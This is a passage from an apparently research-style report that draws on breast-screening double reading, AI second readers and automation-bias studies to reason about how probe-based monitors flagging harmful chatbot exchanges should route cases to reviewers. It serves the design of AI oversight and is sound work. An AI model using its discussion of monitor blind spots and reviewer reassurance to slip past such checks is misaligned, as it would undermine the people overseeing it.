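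Neither of the January studies compares flagging with steering or measures how human reviewers respond to flags. In both cascades a language model makes the second judgement, so rechecking 55,000 of every million exchanges doesn't bring the fatigue or loss of trust in the probe that could affect human reviewers. Anthropic lists offline monitoring and access controls among its other safeguards, and a developer could have people read flagged conversations as part of these. At the rates in the shadow deployment, a reviewer spending two minutes on each exchange would need about 17 hours to read the 500 refusals from a million exchanges, and more than 1,800 hours to read everything the probe escalated.

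## Trials of a second reader in breast screening

Breast screening provides much better evidence of how people respond to flags than the studies of Claude and Gemini, because in many European programmes two people judge every woman's images. Some have also tried software as a second or third reader, which is closer to adding a probe.

### How double reading works

In double reading, two radiologists or other trained readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and separately decide whether anything looks suspicious. If the programme decides that something needs a closer look, it recalls the woman for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy.

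Programmes differ in how they handle disagreements. Some recall every woman flagged by either reader. Others have a third reader arbitrate, or hold a consensus meeting where two or more readers discuss the images. The arbiter is not always independent. In the Danish programme described in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the arbiter knows both earlier verdicts and may have given one of them.

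An interval cancer is a cancer diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. Some were visible on the original images, while others developed later. Programmes count them as misses when they estimate sensitivity. In Norwegian data from *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, for every 1,000 examinations, readers sent 88 to consensus, recalled 32 and found 6.1 cancers. There were also 1.7 interval cancers per 1,000 examinations, so sensitivity was about 78%.

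Fewer than 1% of the women screened have cancer, but that rate is still far higher than the one harmful exchange in 10,000 assumed in the earlier screening example. Flags from an equally accurate detector are therefore correct more often in breast screening.

### What a second reader adds

In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) studied 99,013 Dutch examinations. The programme recalled every woman flagged by either of two radiologists. The first reader's flags led to 2,928 recalls, which found 616 cancers. The second reader added 612 recalls and found 82 more cancers, which raised detection by 13%. Of these extra recalls, 13% found cancer, compared with 21% of the first reader's.

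The first reader missed 250 cancers, including interval cancers and a few found in other ways. The second reader caught 82 of them, about a third. The first reader's sensitivity was 71%, so an equally skilled second reader with independent errors would have caught about 178. Part of the shortfall arises because some interval cancers were not yet visible at screening.

The extra cancers also tended to be less aggressive. Among the invasive ones, 59% had the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. Some slow-growing cancers would never have caused harm, and finding these is called overdiagnosis.

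Second reading with arbitration can find more cancers than a single reader while recalling fewer women, because the arbiter can overrule either reader's flags. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. The first readers flagged 58,863 women and detected 8,783 cancers. After second reading and arbitration, the programme recalled 45,768 women (22% fewer) and found 9,656 cancers (10% more).

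Those figures make arbitration look somewhat better than it was. If an arbiter wrongly dismissed a first reader's flag, the cancer would be missing from both totals. Some centres also arbitrated cases that both readers had flagged, which lowered recalls further.

The central meta-analysis, *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection* (Taylor and Potts, 2008), pooled 17 studies that compared double reading with single reading. Double reading generally raised both cancer detection and recalls. With arbitration, it raised detection (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio 1.02 to 1.15) but lowered recalls (0.92 to 0.96).

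Taylor and Potts also pooled ten studies of single readers using computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marks suspicious spots. The interval was 0.96 to 1.13 for detection and 1.09 to 1.12 for recall. They conclude that there are strong grounds for preferring double reading with arbitration. The recall figures support this, but the detection intervals overlap too much to show that a human second reader finds more cancers than CAD. *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, the fuller account of the same work, adds that the effect on recall varied considerably between studies.

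### Hiding the first reader's verdict

A blinded second reader does not know what the first reader decided. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015) tested whether blinding matters by alternating blinded and non-blinded reading each month in part of the Netherlands. The study covered 87,487 examinations, and the programme recalled every woman whose readers disagreed.

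Sensitivity was 83% with blinding and 76% without it, and the recall rate was 3.3% with blinding and 2.8% without it. Klompenhouwer and colleagues estimate that, per 1,000 women screened, blinding would find 0.9 more cancers at screening, leave 0.6 fewer interval cancers and lead to 4.4 more recalls. The difference in cancers found at screening could be due to chance (*p* = 0.14), but the difference in sensitivity is less likely to be (*p* = 0.01). Alternating blinded and unblinded reading by month is a weaker design than randomising, though it is hard to see why women screened in blinded months would have had cancers that were easier to find.

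In England, where a third opinion settles disagreements, blinding had a different effect. Cooper and colleagues compared women whose second reader was blinded with those whose second reader was not:

- Sensitivity was almost identical, at 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without.
- Recalls fell from 4.16% to 3.96% with blinding.
- The share of recalls that found cancer rose from 20.6% to 22.1%.

The English second readers who could see the first reader's verdict tended to copy recalls. When the first reader had flagged a woman, they disagreed 33.0% of the time, compared with 38.6% for blinded second readers. Each copied flag avoided arbitration, where a colleague might have dismissed it. But second readers did not seem to copy normal verdicts. When the first reader had not flagged a woman attending for the first time, the second reader flagged her about 2.3% of the time, blinded or not.

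The lower sensitivity in the Dutch programme suggests that non-blinded second readers let some wrong normal verdicts stand. Copied recalls can't explain it, because the programme recalled every woman the first reader flagged. The second readers may have been more reluctant to disagree than those in England because a single flag led directly to a recall, whereas in England someone else would check it. Neither study tested this explanation.

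The English study is also weaker evidence about cause. Most centres used only one method, and centres that blinded their readers may have differed in other ways. First readers also flagged slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded, which copying by the second reader can't explain. However, the six centres that used both methods gave similar results for recalls.

Arbitration can also remove much of the sensitivity gained by blinding. Cooper and colleagues describe a follow-on study of the Dutch examinations in which a third reader settled the disagreements retrospectively. Blinded reading with arbitration would have had a sensitivity of 76%, the same as non-blinded reading without arbitration, but the recall rate would have been 2.2% instead of 2.8%. *Independent Double Reading of Screening* (Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues, 2004), an earlier Dutch study, also found that arbitration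 panels could dismiss real cancers, although recalling all the disputed cases at repeat screenings would have raised detection only from 4.4 to 4.5 per 1,000.

These studies suggest that a company using a probe should ask reviewers to judge each case before they see the probe's score. Reviewers who receive only flagged cases will still know that each one was flagged. Mixing in unflagged cases would hide which cases were flagged but take more of the reviewers' time.

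### Software as a blinded reader

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 publications, distinguishes several roles for software in double reading. Software can read independently, determine how many people read each examination, or mark images for a person to judge. A probe used as a separate monitor most resembles an independent reader.

ScreenTrustCAD, at a Stockholm hospital, is the largest paired test of AI as a second reader described here. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and a commercial AI system read the mammograms of 55,581 women. Neither radiologist knew the other's assessment or the software's. If any of the three flagged a woman's mammograms, two radiologists discussed them and decided whether to recall her. During that discussion,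 they could see the software's score and any areas it had marked.

Because all three readers judged every woman, the researchers could calculate what different combinations would have found:

| Readers | Sent to consensus | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and software | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| Software alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
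| Two radiologists and software | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with software raised cancer detection by 4% (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%) and slightly lowered recalls. For every 100,000 women screened, it would also save 100,000 readings but add about 1,560 consensus discussions. Adding the software as a third reader raised detection by 8% but required 1,898 extra discussions, or 100 for each additional cancer detected.

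The software added more than a stronger reader with the radiologists' weaknesses would have. On its own, it found slightly fewer cancers than the two radiologists together, but it found 19 that both had missed. In a statement from the hospital, Capio Sankt Göran, Dembrower says radiologists tend to agree with one another and see the same things.

In the paired design, every combination of readers judged the same women, so differences between groups of women cannot affect the comparison. However, the consensus panel saw the software's results in every case, so the figures for two radiologists do not exactly match ordinary practice. Women whom nobody flagged, or whom the panel dismissed, did not have biopsies, so the study measures which combination found more cancers but not how many each missed.

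### Flags that only the software raised

ScreenTrustCAD's totals also show how the panel treated flags from different readers. Subtracting one combination from another gives the following figures:

| Who raised the flag | Sent to consensus | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 1,898 | 87 (5%) | 19 |
| One or both radiologists, but not software | 2,840 | 855 (30%) | 23 |
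| Software and at least one radiologist | 1,264 | 774 (61%) | 227 |

The panel recalled 30% of the women flagged only by radiologists and 5% of those flagged only by the software. Cancer was found in 3% of the radiologist-only recalls and 22% of the software-only recalls, so both kinds of flag led to about one detected cancer per 100 discussions.

Dembrower and colleagues suspect that panels tended to dismiss software-only flags because they knew that two readers had found nothing in the images. If so, the study may underestimate how many cancers the software could help find. Panels seem to have required stronger evidence for these flags, which would explain why such a large share of the few recalls found cancer.

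But the panel may also have been right to dismiss most of them. Radiologists could consider earlier mammograms or a lump the woman had reported, which gave their flags some support that the software's lacked. The share of dismissed women who had cancer would show whether the panel was right, and the researchers planned to check later for interval cancers among these women.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller German study that added a different AI system to double reading for 15,356 women. The radiologists again made their first judgement without seeing the software's result. The software sent another 861 women to consensus, and the panel was more receptive than in the earlier study, recalling 149 of them (17%). These recalls found ten cancers, in addition to the 105 found by two-reader screening alone.

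The German panel recalled software-only flags more than three times as often as the Stockholm panel, yet found only slightly more cancers per flag (1.2% compared with 1.0%). The women in the German study also had more cancer overall. This is some evidence that the Stockholm panel did not miss many cancers by dismissing so many flags, but the counts of 19 and ten cancers are too small to be sure.

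When software acted as a third reader, the number of extra recalls per extra cancer detected varied widely. It was about 15 in the German study, fewer than five in Stockholm, and about three in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, which reported 70 extra recalls and 24 extra cancers. The programme in that paper sent cases that only the software had flagged to a separate human review instead of the usual panel. Before live use, it also raised the software's threshold to suit the reviewers' workload, which reduced the share of examinations needing extra review from about 11% to 7%.

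The German study also illustrates why it may be better to add a different reader than to replace an existing one. Nine of the ten cancers that only the software found were invasive, and all nine were of a relatively slow-growing type. The software missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Lehnen and colleagues estimate that one radiologist and the software would have found 110 or 111 cancers, compared with 105 for two radiologists and 115 for all three readers. These totals exclude any cancers that all three missed.

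### A warning after the radiologist's verdict

Another German study tested a warning that appears only when a radiologist is about to pass a suspicious examination. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe PRAIM, which followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 463,094.)

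The software, made by Vara, tagged examinations that looked clearly normal and had a "safety net" for those that looked highly suspicious. The radiologist first judged the images without the safety net. If the radiologist called a highly suspicious examination normal, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could then accept or reject the alert.

In the 260,739 examinations where at least one reader used the software, it worked as follows:

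1. The software rated 3,959 examinations (1.5%) as highly suspicious.
2. It showed an alert in 2,233 of them (0.9% of all examinations).
3. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts (48%).
4. The programme recalled 541 of those women.
5. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 204 of them.

About one alert in 11 therefore led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 100 software-only flags in Stockholm. The safety net had a much stricter threshold, rating 1.5% of examinations as highly suspicious, while the Stockholm software flagged 5.7%. An alert also required only one radiologist to have judged the examination normal, whereas a software-only flag in Stockholm required two.

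For the same reason, the safety net did not necessarily prevent 204 missed cancers. The other radiologist might have flagged some of those women anyway. To find out how many extra cancers the safety net caught, the study would have needed to record the second reader's verdict in each case before any alert appeared.

Half of the alerts that a radiologist had accepted led to recall after the consensus meeting, compared with 36% of all the cases that reached consensus in the software group. In Stockholm, by contrast, the panel recalled only 5% of software-only flags. The alerts concerned more suspicious images, but a colleague's support for the flag may also have made recall more likely.

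This design resembles one in which a probe alerts a reviewer only after the reviewer has passed a case. The reviewer's first judgement is preserved, and the reviewer is interrupted only when the two disagree. But the reviewer still has to read every case, which would be impractical for most chatbot traffic. A language model could read every exchange instead, as in Basu and colleagues' triage task, with a person judging only the disagreements.

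### When radiologists choose whether to use the software

PRAIM is weaker evidence of the software's overall effect because radiologists chose whether to use it for each examination, and they tended to use it for easier cases. The software tagged 59% of examinations as normal in the group where radiologists used it and 53% in the control group.

Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the software's own rating and for which radiologists read the images. The adjustment changed the results considerably:

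| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection rose by 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalls hardly changed, compared with unadjusted rises of about 7% in detection and 16% in recalls. The adjustment is reasonable, and the result held under several other methods. A comparison that should have shown no effect showed a difference of only 0.8%, although its interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. The conclusion still depends on whether the adjustment accounted for the main reasons radiologists chose to use the software.

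Much of the adjusted gain was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. Detection of this form rose by 68%. Detection of invasive cancer rose by 8%, which could be due to chance.

Unlike the safety net, the normal tags were meant to save time. Radiologists took a median of 16 seconds to read a tagged examination and 30 seconds to read one with neither a tag nor a safety-net rating. In the software group, they found cancer in 20 of the 154,891 tagged examinations. In the control group, where radiologists could not see the tags, they found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that the software had rated normal. The control group's rate was nearly twice as high, so the tags may have led radiologists to miss a few cancers, but the numbers are small and the groups differed in other ways.

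### Triage and visible marks in a randomised trial

The strongest evidence on software in breast screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women and analysed 105,915. Half the women had ordinary double reading. For the other half, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University, which ran the trial with partners.

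*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) collects the results of the trial's three analyses. The recall and false-positive figures below cover the first 80,033 women, and the other figures cover the full trial.

| | With software | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
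| Recalled | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |

With the software, radiologists found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) while doing 44% fewer readings. Women were randomly assigned to the groups, so the software very likely caused the difference in detection.

MASAI tested several changes together, so it can't show which one led to more cancers being found. Fewer readings alone would not have done so, so the gain probably came from the software's marks and scores, or from closer attention to the women with the highest scores. Because the radiologists could see the software's output, the trial is evidence about triage and visible help, not about adding an independent judgement. A similar design for a chatbot would use a probe's score to decide how many reviewers read each exchange, and would show them which passages raised the score.

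*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), the trial's final analysis, tests whether the reduced workload left more cancers undetected. Interval cancers were 12% less common with the software, but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its standard for being no worse than double reading but did not show that interval cancers fell. In comments reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), Gommers acknowledges that the trial was too small to show superiority on this measure.

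Detection rose by 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by about 0.2. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped the women, or some of the cancers may have been overdiagnosed. Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues (2026), in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, favour the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But some small invasive cancers grow too slowly to cause harm, and the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

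Bertolaccini and colleagues report that Italy's guideline panel now suggests using software to decide whether one or two people read each mammogram. This recommendation fits the approach tested in the MASAI trial.

### How much the study design matters

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies published up to the end of 2025, analysing different study designs separately. In five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, detection was 22% higher with software (95% confidence interval 8% to 37%). In three randomised or paired studies it was 13% higher, but the interval ran from 17% lower to 55% higher.

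They argue that confounding would produce the larger gains seen in the non-randomised studies. The warning is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. MASAI alone found a larger gain than the non-randomised average, and the studies in the randomised and paired group used software in different ways. That group's interval is wide because it contains few studies and they differ from one another.

MASAI was the only randomised trial in the meta-analysis. The evidence for an independent second signal therefore comes mainly from ScreenTrustCAD's paired readings and the Dutch comparison of alternate months. A more direct test would randomise women to double reading with or without a blinded software reader, and follow everyone until the next screening round. Researchers could then count the cancers among women flagged only by the software, whether or not the panel recalled them.

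## Computer-aided detection and its effect on readers

Radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) long before the AI systems in these trials. CAD marked suspicious spots but gave no verdict. Studies of CAD show how seeing a second signal affects the judgement that the signal is meant to check.

### One reader and many marks

A radiologist using CAD first examines the images, then displays the software's marks, looks again at the marked places and decides whether to recall the woman. The early software was meant to draw attention to spots the reader had overlooked, not to help judge whether a visible spot was cancer.

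Most of the marks that CAD placed on mammograms were false. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) cites evaluations of a leading product, R2 ImageChecker, which marked about 90% of cancers but placed about two marks on the average examination. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) estimates that, on the most optimistic view, CAD would reveal one otherwise missed cancer per 1,000 women, and radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

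Marks can also make readers recall more women without making them better at recognising cancer. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 examinations, 31 of them from women later diagnosed with interval cancers. With CAD, they caught 42% of the cancers instead of 32%, but also recalled 24% of the women without cancer instead of 17%. If suspicion scores for women with and without cancer followed bell curves of equal width, the AUROC would be about 0.64 both with and without CAD. The radiologists could have achieved much the same result by lowering their thresholds for recall.

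### American clinics with and without CAD

American regulators approved CAD in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, raised its payments for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

According to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, a team led by Joshua Fenton studied 43 mammography facilities from 1998 to 2002. Seven of them adopted CAD during that time. Lehman and colleagues later compared digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, 495,818 read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. The table gives Fenton's unadjusted figures for the seven facilities and Lehman's estimates for the larger registry.

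| | Seven facilities, before CAD | Seven facilities, after CAD | Registry, without CAD | Registry, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

At the seven facilities, recalls rose by nearly a third and biopsies by 20%, while the number of cancers found hardly changed. Sensitivity also rose, but this could be due to chance, because only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. The before-and-after figures look like the effect of a lower threshold, as in the test with 19 radiologists. Fenton's team also fitted a model to all 43 facilities, adjusting for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities. The model gave an AUROC of 0.871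 with CAD and 0.919 without, so the finding that CAD made readers less accurate depends on those adjustments. A follow-up study in 2011, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, again found more recalls and no gain in sensitivity.

In Lehman's registry, CAD no longer raised recalls, but it did not improve sensitivity. Of the measures in the table, only detection of ductal carcinoma in situ clearly differed, and it was higher with CAD. Lehman and colleagues also estimated overall accuracy for 135 of the radiologists, using a version of AUROC limited to the false-alarm rates seen in the data. It was 0.84 with CAD and 0.88 without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. They urge caution about this last result because it comes from a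 subgroup.

### An English trial with a better result

CADET II, a trial led by Fiona Gilbert, tested whether one reader with CAD could replace two readers. Its report, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), covers 31,057 women at three English centres. More than nine in ten had their films read both ways, which allowed the trial to compare the two methods on the same women.

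Two readers found 199 of the 227 cancers in this group, and one reader with CAD found 198, with recall rates of 3.4% and 3.9% respectively. The 227 include every cancer found by either method, so the two methods had 170 in common and each found nearly 30 that the other missed. But different people did the two kinds of reading, and two teams without CAD would also have missed different cancers. The trial had no group read by one person without CAD, so it can't show how many cancers the marks helped to find.

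The American studies compared one reader with CAD to one reader without it, which CADET II did not do. Their results are still hard to reconcile with the trial's. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008) reports that double reading increases detection by 4% to 14%. If CAD matched a second reader, it should have given a single reader a similar gain. But the confidence interval in Lehman's registry allows a rise in sensitivity of only about one percentage point.

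Confounding may explain part of the difference. In the registry, 73% of the mammograms read with CAD came from women screened about a year earlier, compared with 58% of those read without it. Cancers in recently screened women are harder to catch. In Fenton's data, sensitivity was 77% for women last screened 9 to 15 months earlier and 88% for those last screened 21 to 27 months earlier. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for this, but they could not rule out that radiologists used CAD more often on difficult images. CADET II largely avoided confounding because the same women's films were read with and without CAD.

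Recall rules also differ. The English readers recalled fewer than 4% of women and the American readers about 9% to 13%, so the English readers must have been used to dismissing weak signs. A single reader with CAD has no arbiter to overrule false alarms. Gilbert told AuntMinnie that programmes using CAD should add arbitration to keep recalls low.

Inexperience with the software is a plausible explanation for Fenton's results. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes an American practice where nine radiologists kept their sensitivity high and recalled fewer women when they switched from double reading to single reading with CAD. They had read an average of about 13,200 mammograms with CAD, compared with 821 for the readers in Fenton's study. But inexperience does not explain Lehman's results, which stayed the same after the researchers excluded each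 radiologist's first year with CAD.

The software changed too. Fenton's facilities used early versions on film, CADET II used a later version on film, and Lehman's radiologists read digital images. All three studies describe older technology, so their figures should not be applied to current AI. Hall (July 2026) reported in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* that a newer system helped general radiologists find cancers at a rate similar to that of breast specialists.

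### Cancers that CAD did not mark

The clinic studies measure the net effect of CAD, which can hide harm on the cancers CAD misses. Alberdi and colleagues tested those cases separately. They gave 20 British readers 60 examinations with CAD's marks, and half of the examinations had cancer. CAD had marked only 10 of the 30 cancers correctly. On 11 it had marked only the wrong places, and on nine it had placed no marks. A second group of 19 readers later judged the same examinations without CAD.

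| Correct decisions | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Normal examinations with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Normal examinations with no marks | 94% | 88% |

Overall sensitivity was 52% with CAD and 68% without. It was still lower with CAD, at 61% versus 73%, after excluding six cancers that were probably invisible on the images.

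The researchers could not randomise readers to the two groups, which is an important weakness of the comparison. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The CAD group also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers, although that difference could be due to chance. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the CAD group was more reluctant to recall anyone, which would also explain its better results on normal examinations. But the largest difference by far was on cancers with no marks, as one would expect if readers took a lack of marks as reassurance.

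Such reassurance was reasonable, because all of these readers had taken part in an earlier trial where only 8% to 25% of the unmarked examinations in each set were cancers. In the new set, a third were cancers. The researchers deliberately concealed this change, and many readers seem not to have noticed it. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five thought the marks were more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting.

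Alberdi and colleagues interpret the results as possible automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, when it is wrong. They suggest that readers might search an unmarked image less thoroughly, or might notice something suspicious but decide it is harmless because the software has not marked it. In the second case, readers would be using CAD for a judgement it was not designed to support.

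### Help for some readers, harm for others

The earlier trial allows a stronger comparison because each of its 50 readers judged the same 180 examinations with and without CAD. It found no significant average effect on sensitivity or specificity. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed its data on 60 cancers to see whether gains and losses had cancelled out.

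They used the readings without CAD to rate each reader and each cancer. A reader's score was sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect reader and 0 for one who recalls women at random. A cancer's score was the share of readers who missed it. They then used logistic regression to estimate how CAD changed the chance of a correct decision for each combination of reader and cancer.

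For the 44 weaker readers, CAD raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six strongest readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). Out of 3,000 readings of cancers, this is about 32 more correct decisions in the first group and 13 fewer in the second. Because these effects are small and in opposite directions, they would be easy to miss in an average.

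The second result is tentative because it concerns only six readers and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the data. Those six were also classed as the strongest partly on the same readings that served as their baseline, so luck may have raised the baseline and may explain some of the decline. But luck alone would tend to bring their sensitivity on hard cancers down from 40% towards the other readers' 29%, and the estimated decline takes it lower, to about 26%.

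There is stronger evidence that CAD tended to miss the cancers that readers also found difficult. The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones. It therefore helped least with the cancers for which readers most needed help, and any reassurance from the absence of a mark would have done the most harm in those cases.

### Wrong suggestions from newer AI

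In later experiments, researchers gave radiologists wrong advice on purpose. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram had a suggested grade that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

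Sánchez reports that inexperienced radiologists graded 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. These figures do not show how well the radiologists would have graded the same images without help. The suggestions were also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and real software should be wrong less often.

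An eye-tracking study from the University of Nottingham, published in July 2026, compared readings with and without AI. Its test set of 60 mammograms included 14 on which the AI missed a cancer and 14 on which it raised a false alarm (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). On the cancers the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*. The readings without AI came first, so the order could have affected the results, though practice would normally improve performance in the second round.

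In one example from the study, the AI's output prevented false alarms. The AI marked three places on a normal mammogram but gave them suspicion scores of only 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of ten readers marked something suspicious on that mammogram without AI, and only two did with it. This kind of reassurance is useful when it is right, as it nearly always is in screening, because so few women have cancer. But the few cases where it is wrong are the cancers a second signal is supposed to catch.

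AI advice can mislead radiologists even when it is not obviously wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and co-workers in which six radiologists read 200 examinations without AI, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps showing which areas had influenced it. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's grades by one step. According to the article, the radiologists followed the wrong grades uncomfortably often. The researchers suggest that similar biases may have contributed to the disappointing results of CAD, which are usually blamed on the software's technical limits.

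### How a visible signal creates shared errors

Showing a reviewer a second detector's output can make the two more likely to miss the same cases. Suppose a person reviews 100 harmful exchanges and would miss 20 without help. A probe misses 30, and its misses are unrelated to the reviewer's. If the reviewer acts on every flag and judges the unflagged exchanges as carefully as before, they will miss 20% of the 30 unflagged ones, or 6.

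If the absence of a flag reassures the reviewer, who then misses 40% of the unflagged exchanges, the total rises to 12. The probe still helps, but much less. If the reviewer misses more than two thirds of the unflagged exchanges, they miss more in total with the probe than without it. That threshold falls to 43% if the reviewer also wrongly dismisses a tenth of the correct flags.

The same calculation can be done with Alberdi's figures. Readers without CAD missed 10% of the cancers that the software had marked correctly and 43% of those it had not. Readers with CAD missed 19% and 61%. These rates give an error correlation, φ, between readers and software of about 0.33 without visible marks and 0.40 with them. Most of the correlation came from cancers that were hard for both the readers and the software, and visible marks seem to have added a little more. The increase in the readers' miss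 rate mattered more than the increase in φ, although differences between the two groups may explain part of both.

### Timing, training and the display

An obvious remedy is to have readers judge each case before they see the software's output. Telling them to do so may not be enough. Alberdi and colleagues instructed readers to examine the films first, as did the trial their study built on. The software can instead enforce the order, as PRAIM's safety net did by showing an alert only after the radiologist had judged the examination normal. In MASAI, too, radiologists read each examination without the marks before reading it with them (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*). MASAI's higher detection rate shows that visible marks need not lower overall performance, but the trial did not test the effect of the order.

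People can still be swayed by advice after making a first judgement. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists graded mammograms and then reconsidered them with AI. Sometimes they changed a grade because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, which is the purpose of the design. About as often, they changed it because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Recording the first judgement at least lets a hospital see which decisions the software changed and whether those changes were improvements.

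The evidence on training is mixed. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD with single reader works for breast screening, Spanish say* (2014) reports that single reading with CAD worked as well as double reading with arbitration at a Spanish centre, provided the readers were experienced. Experience also reduced the effect of wrong advice in Dratsch's experiment. But warnings may do little, since *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

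RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* reports that Dratsch suggests showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. A probability is more informative than the presence or absence of a mark, but a low one can still give false reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the Nottingham researchers recommend choosing the AI's threshold carefully.

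*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes another design, in which the software shows its finding for a spot only when the reader selects it. Unselected areas stay unmarked whether or not the software has found anything there, so a blank area is no longer a sign of safety. A reader who selects a suspicious spot and gets no result may still be wrongly reassured about it.

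A company that shows probe scores to its reviewers can test for this effect by mixing harmful exchanges that the probe misses into ordinary traffic, so that reviewers do not expect them. Randomly choosing which reviewers see the scores would avoid the main weakness of Alberdi's study. If the reviewers who see the scores miss more of these exchanges, the company can subtract the additional misses from the extra cases that the probe's flags help reviewers catch.

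## Alert-fatigue studies and the response to frequent warnings

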